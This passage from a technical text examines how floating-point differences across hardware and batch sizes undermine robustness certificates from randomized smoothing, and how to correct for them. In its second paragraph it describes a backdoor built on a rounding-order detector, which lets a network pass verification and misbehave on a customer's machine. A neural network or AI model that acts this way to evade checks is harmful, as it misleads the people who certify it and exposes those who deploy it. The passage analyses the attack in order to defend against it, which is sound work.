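Smoothing's protection holds only while the machine computes the same F. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output the network produces when deployed. A theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, because the deployed output depends on the precision and order of the operations. Szász and colleagues report that this output can vary with the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), the software library and the hardware.

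They built networks that detect these differences. The detector is a single unit that adds up its weights, and it can use a number ω so large that ω + 1 rounds back to ω. In single precision, 2²⁴ is such a number. With the weights ω, 1 and −ω, a machine that adds from left to right gets

(ω ⊕ 1) ⊖ ω = 0,

but one that combines ω and −ω first gets 1. The network can use this result to switch on a backdoor, so that it behaves well on the verifier's terms and badly on a particular customer's machine.

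Szász and colleagues did not test smoothing. The same detector would work against it if the developer certified F on one machine and the customer ran it on another. All 100,000 votes could be correct for the first machine but give the customer no information about the second. Voráček and Hein's sound procedure would not help, because it controls the noisy images and does not change F. But if the customer repeated the certification on the second machine, the votes would come from the network with the backdoor on, and the new certificate would be true for that network.

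The difference can also arise by accident. A developer might certify images with batches of 1,000 noisy copies and later label new images with batches of 100. If the batch size changes the order of the additions, the network computes a slightly different function in each case, and the certificate applies only to the first.

A copy's position within a batch might also affect its rounding. This is less serious because the labels are still independent, and Hoeffding's bound does not require every copy to have the same chance of getting label A. The certificate then applies to a smoothed classifier that uses the same mixture of functions.

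The certificate is not justified if a copy's label depends on the other copies in its batch, for example because the program computes a scaling factor from the whole batch. In the worst case, all the copies in a batch get the same label. With batches of 1,000, the 100,000 votes would then amount to 100 independent ones, and even if all of them agreed, they would support a radius of only 1.5σ instead of 3.81σ. Even 1.5σ would not be justified, because the rest of the batch also consists of noisy copies of the image. If an attacker changed the image, those copies would change too, and F would no longer be the same function.

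Verifiers that reason about the weights can have an advantage over smoothing. Murray's bound on the rounding error in a layer holds for any order of the additions, so one certificate can cover many machines, whereas a smoothing certificate covers only the function that the program ran. The bound does not yet cover combined operations, hardware-specific routines or low-precision accelerators, which Murray leaves to future work.

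### Correcting for disagreement

Recertifying on every machine would be safe but slow. A faster option is to measure how often the deployed version F′ disagrees with the certified version F, and then apply the correction that Ugare and colleagues use for compressed networks. The argument for this correction works for any two versions.

Suppose F returns A on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, and F and F′ disagree on at most a fraction ζ of them. F′ can fail to return A only on copies where F also fails or where the two disagree, so F′ returns A on at least a fraction p − ζ. If p − ζ is above ½, the smoothing theorem applies directly to F′, with p − ζ in place of p.

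With p = 0.99 and ζ = 0.01, the share falls to 0.98 and the radius from 2.33σ to 2.05σ. The same ζ reduces the radius much less when the vote is close. If the share falls from 0.60 to 0.59, the radius shrinks by less than 0.03σ.

The comparison of the two versions only has to cover noisy copies of the certified image x, because the theorem applies to attacked images given a valid share for F′ at x.

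To estimate ζ, Ugare and colleagues save the seeds from the original certification, recreate the same noisy copies, run F′ on them and count the disagreements. They compute ζ from this count as a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. The estimate has its own failure probability, which they add to α. They don't need a fresh set of noisy copies, because adding the two probabilities is valid even if the errors are related. The sound procedure suits this comparison especially well because its noise consists of integers, which a developer can store and reproduce exactly on another machine.

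The method saves time because a share near 0 takes fewer samples to estimate than one near ½. In one calculation, reaching the same accuracy took 41,500 samples for a true share of 5% and 216,900 for 50%. The whole certification ran up to 4.1 times as fast as starting from scratch. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights led to about as much disagreement as converting the weights to 8-bit integers, with an average bound on ζ of at most 0.010. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapts the idea to models that classify pictures by comparing them with text.

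The saving disappears when p is close to 1. Suppose all 100,000 original votes agreed, and a check of 1,000 copies finds no disagreement. With a failure probability of 0.001, the upper bound on ζ is still 0.0069, which lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. Checking all 100,000 copies without finding a disagreement would raise it to 3.64σ, but with that many copies the developer could certify F′ from scratch. Ugare and colleagues therefore sample the new network directly when p is above a threshold.

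Ugare and colleagues evaluated compressed networks rather than changes of batch size or hardware. Such changes would probably give a much smaller ζ on ordinary networks, since they affect only the last digits of each number. But the developer still has to measure ζ under the conditions in which the classifier will run. If the system uses several batch sizes or types of processor, it is safest to use the largest ζ measured across them. However, a network with a detector can behave differently in a setting the developer didn't test, even if it behaves identically in all the tested ones.

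Integer arithmetic would remove the disagreement, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as none overflows. A network that runs entirely in integers, like the one Lin, Lou and colleagues built for phones, can therefore compute the same F on different processors and at different batch sizes. Jia and Rinard suggest a related step for verifiers. If every value that passes between layers is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. When s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the machine can recover the exact value by rounding each result to the nearest multiple. The machine then runs the same network that the verifier analysed, but researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.
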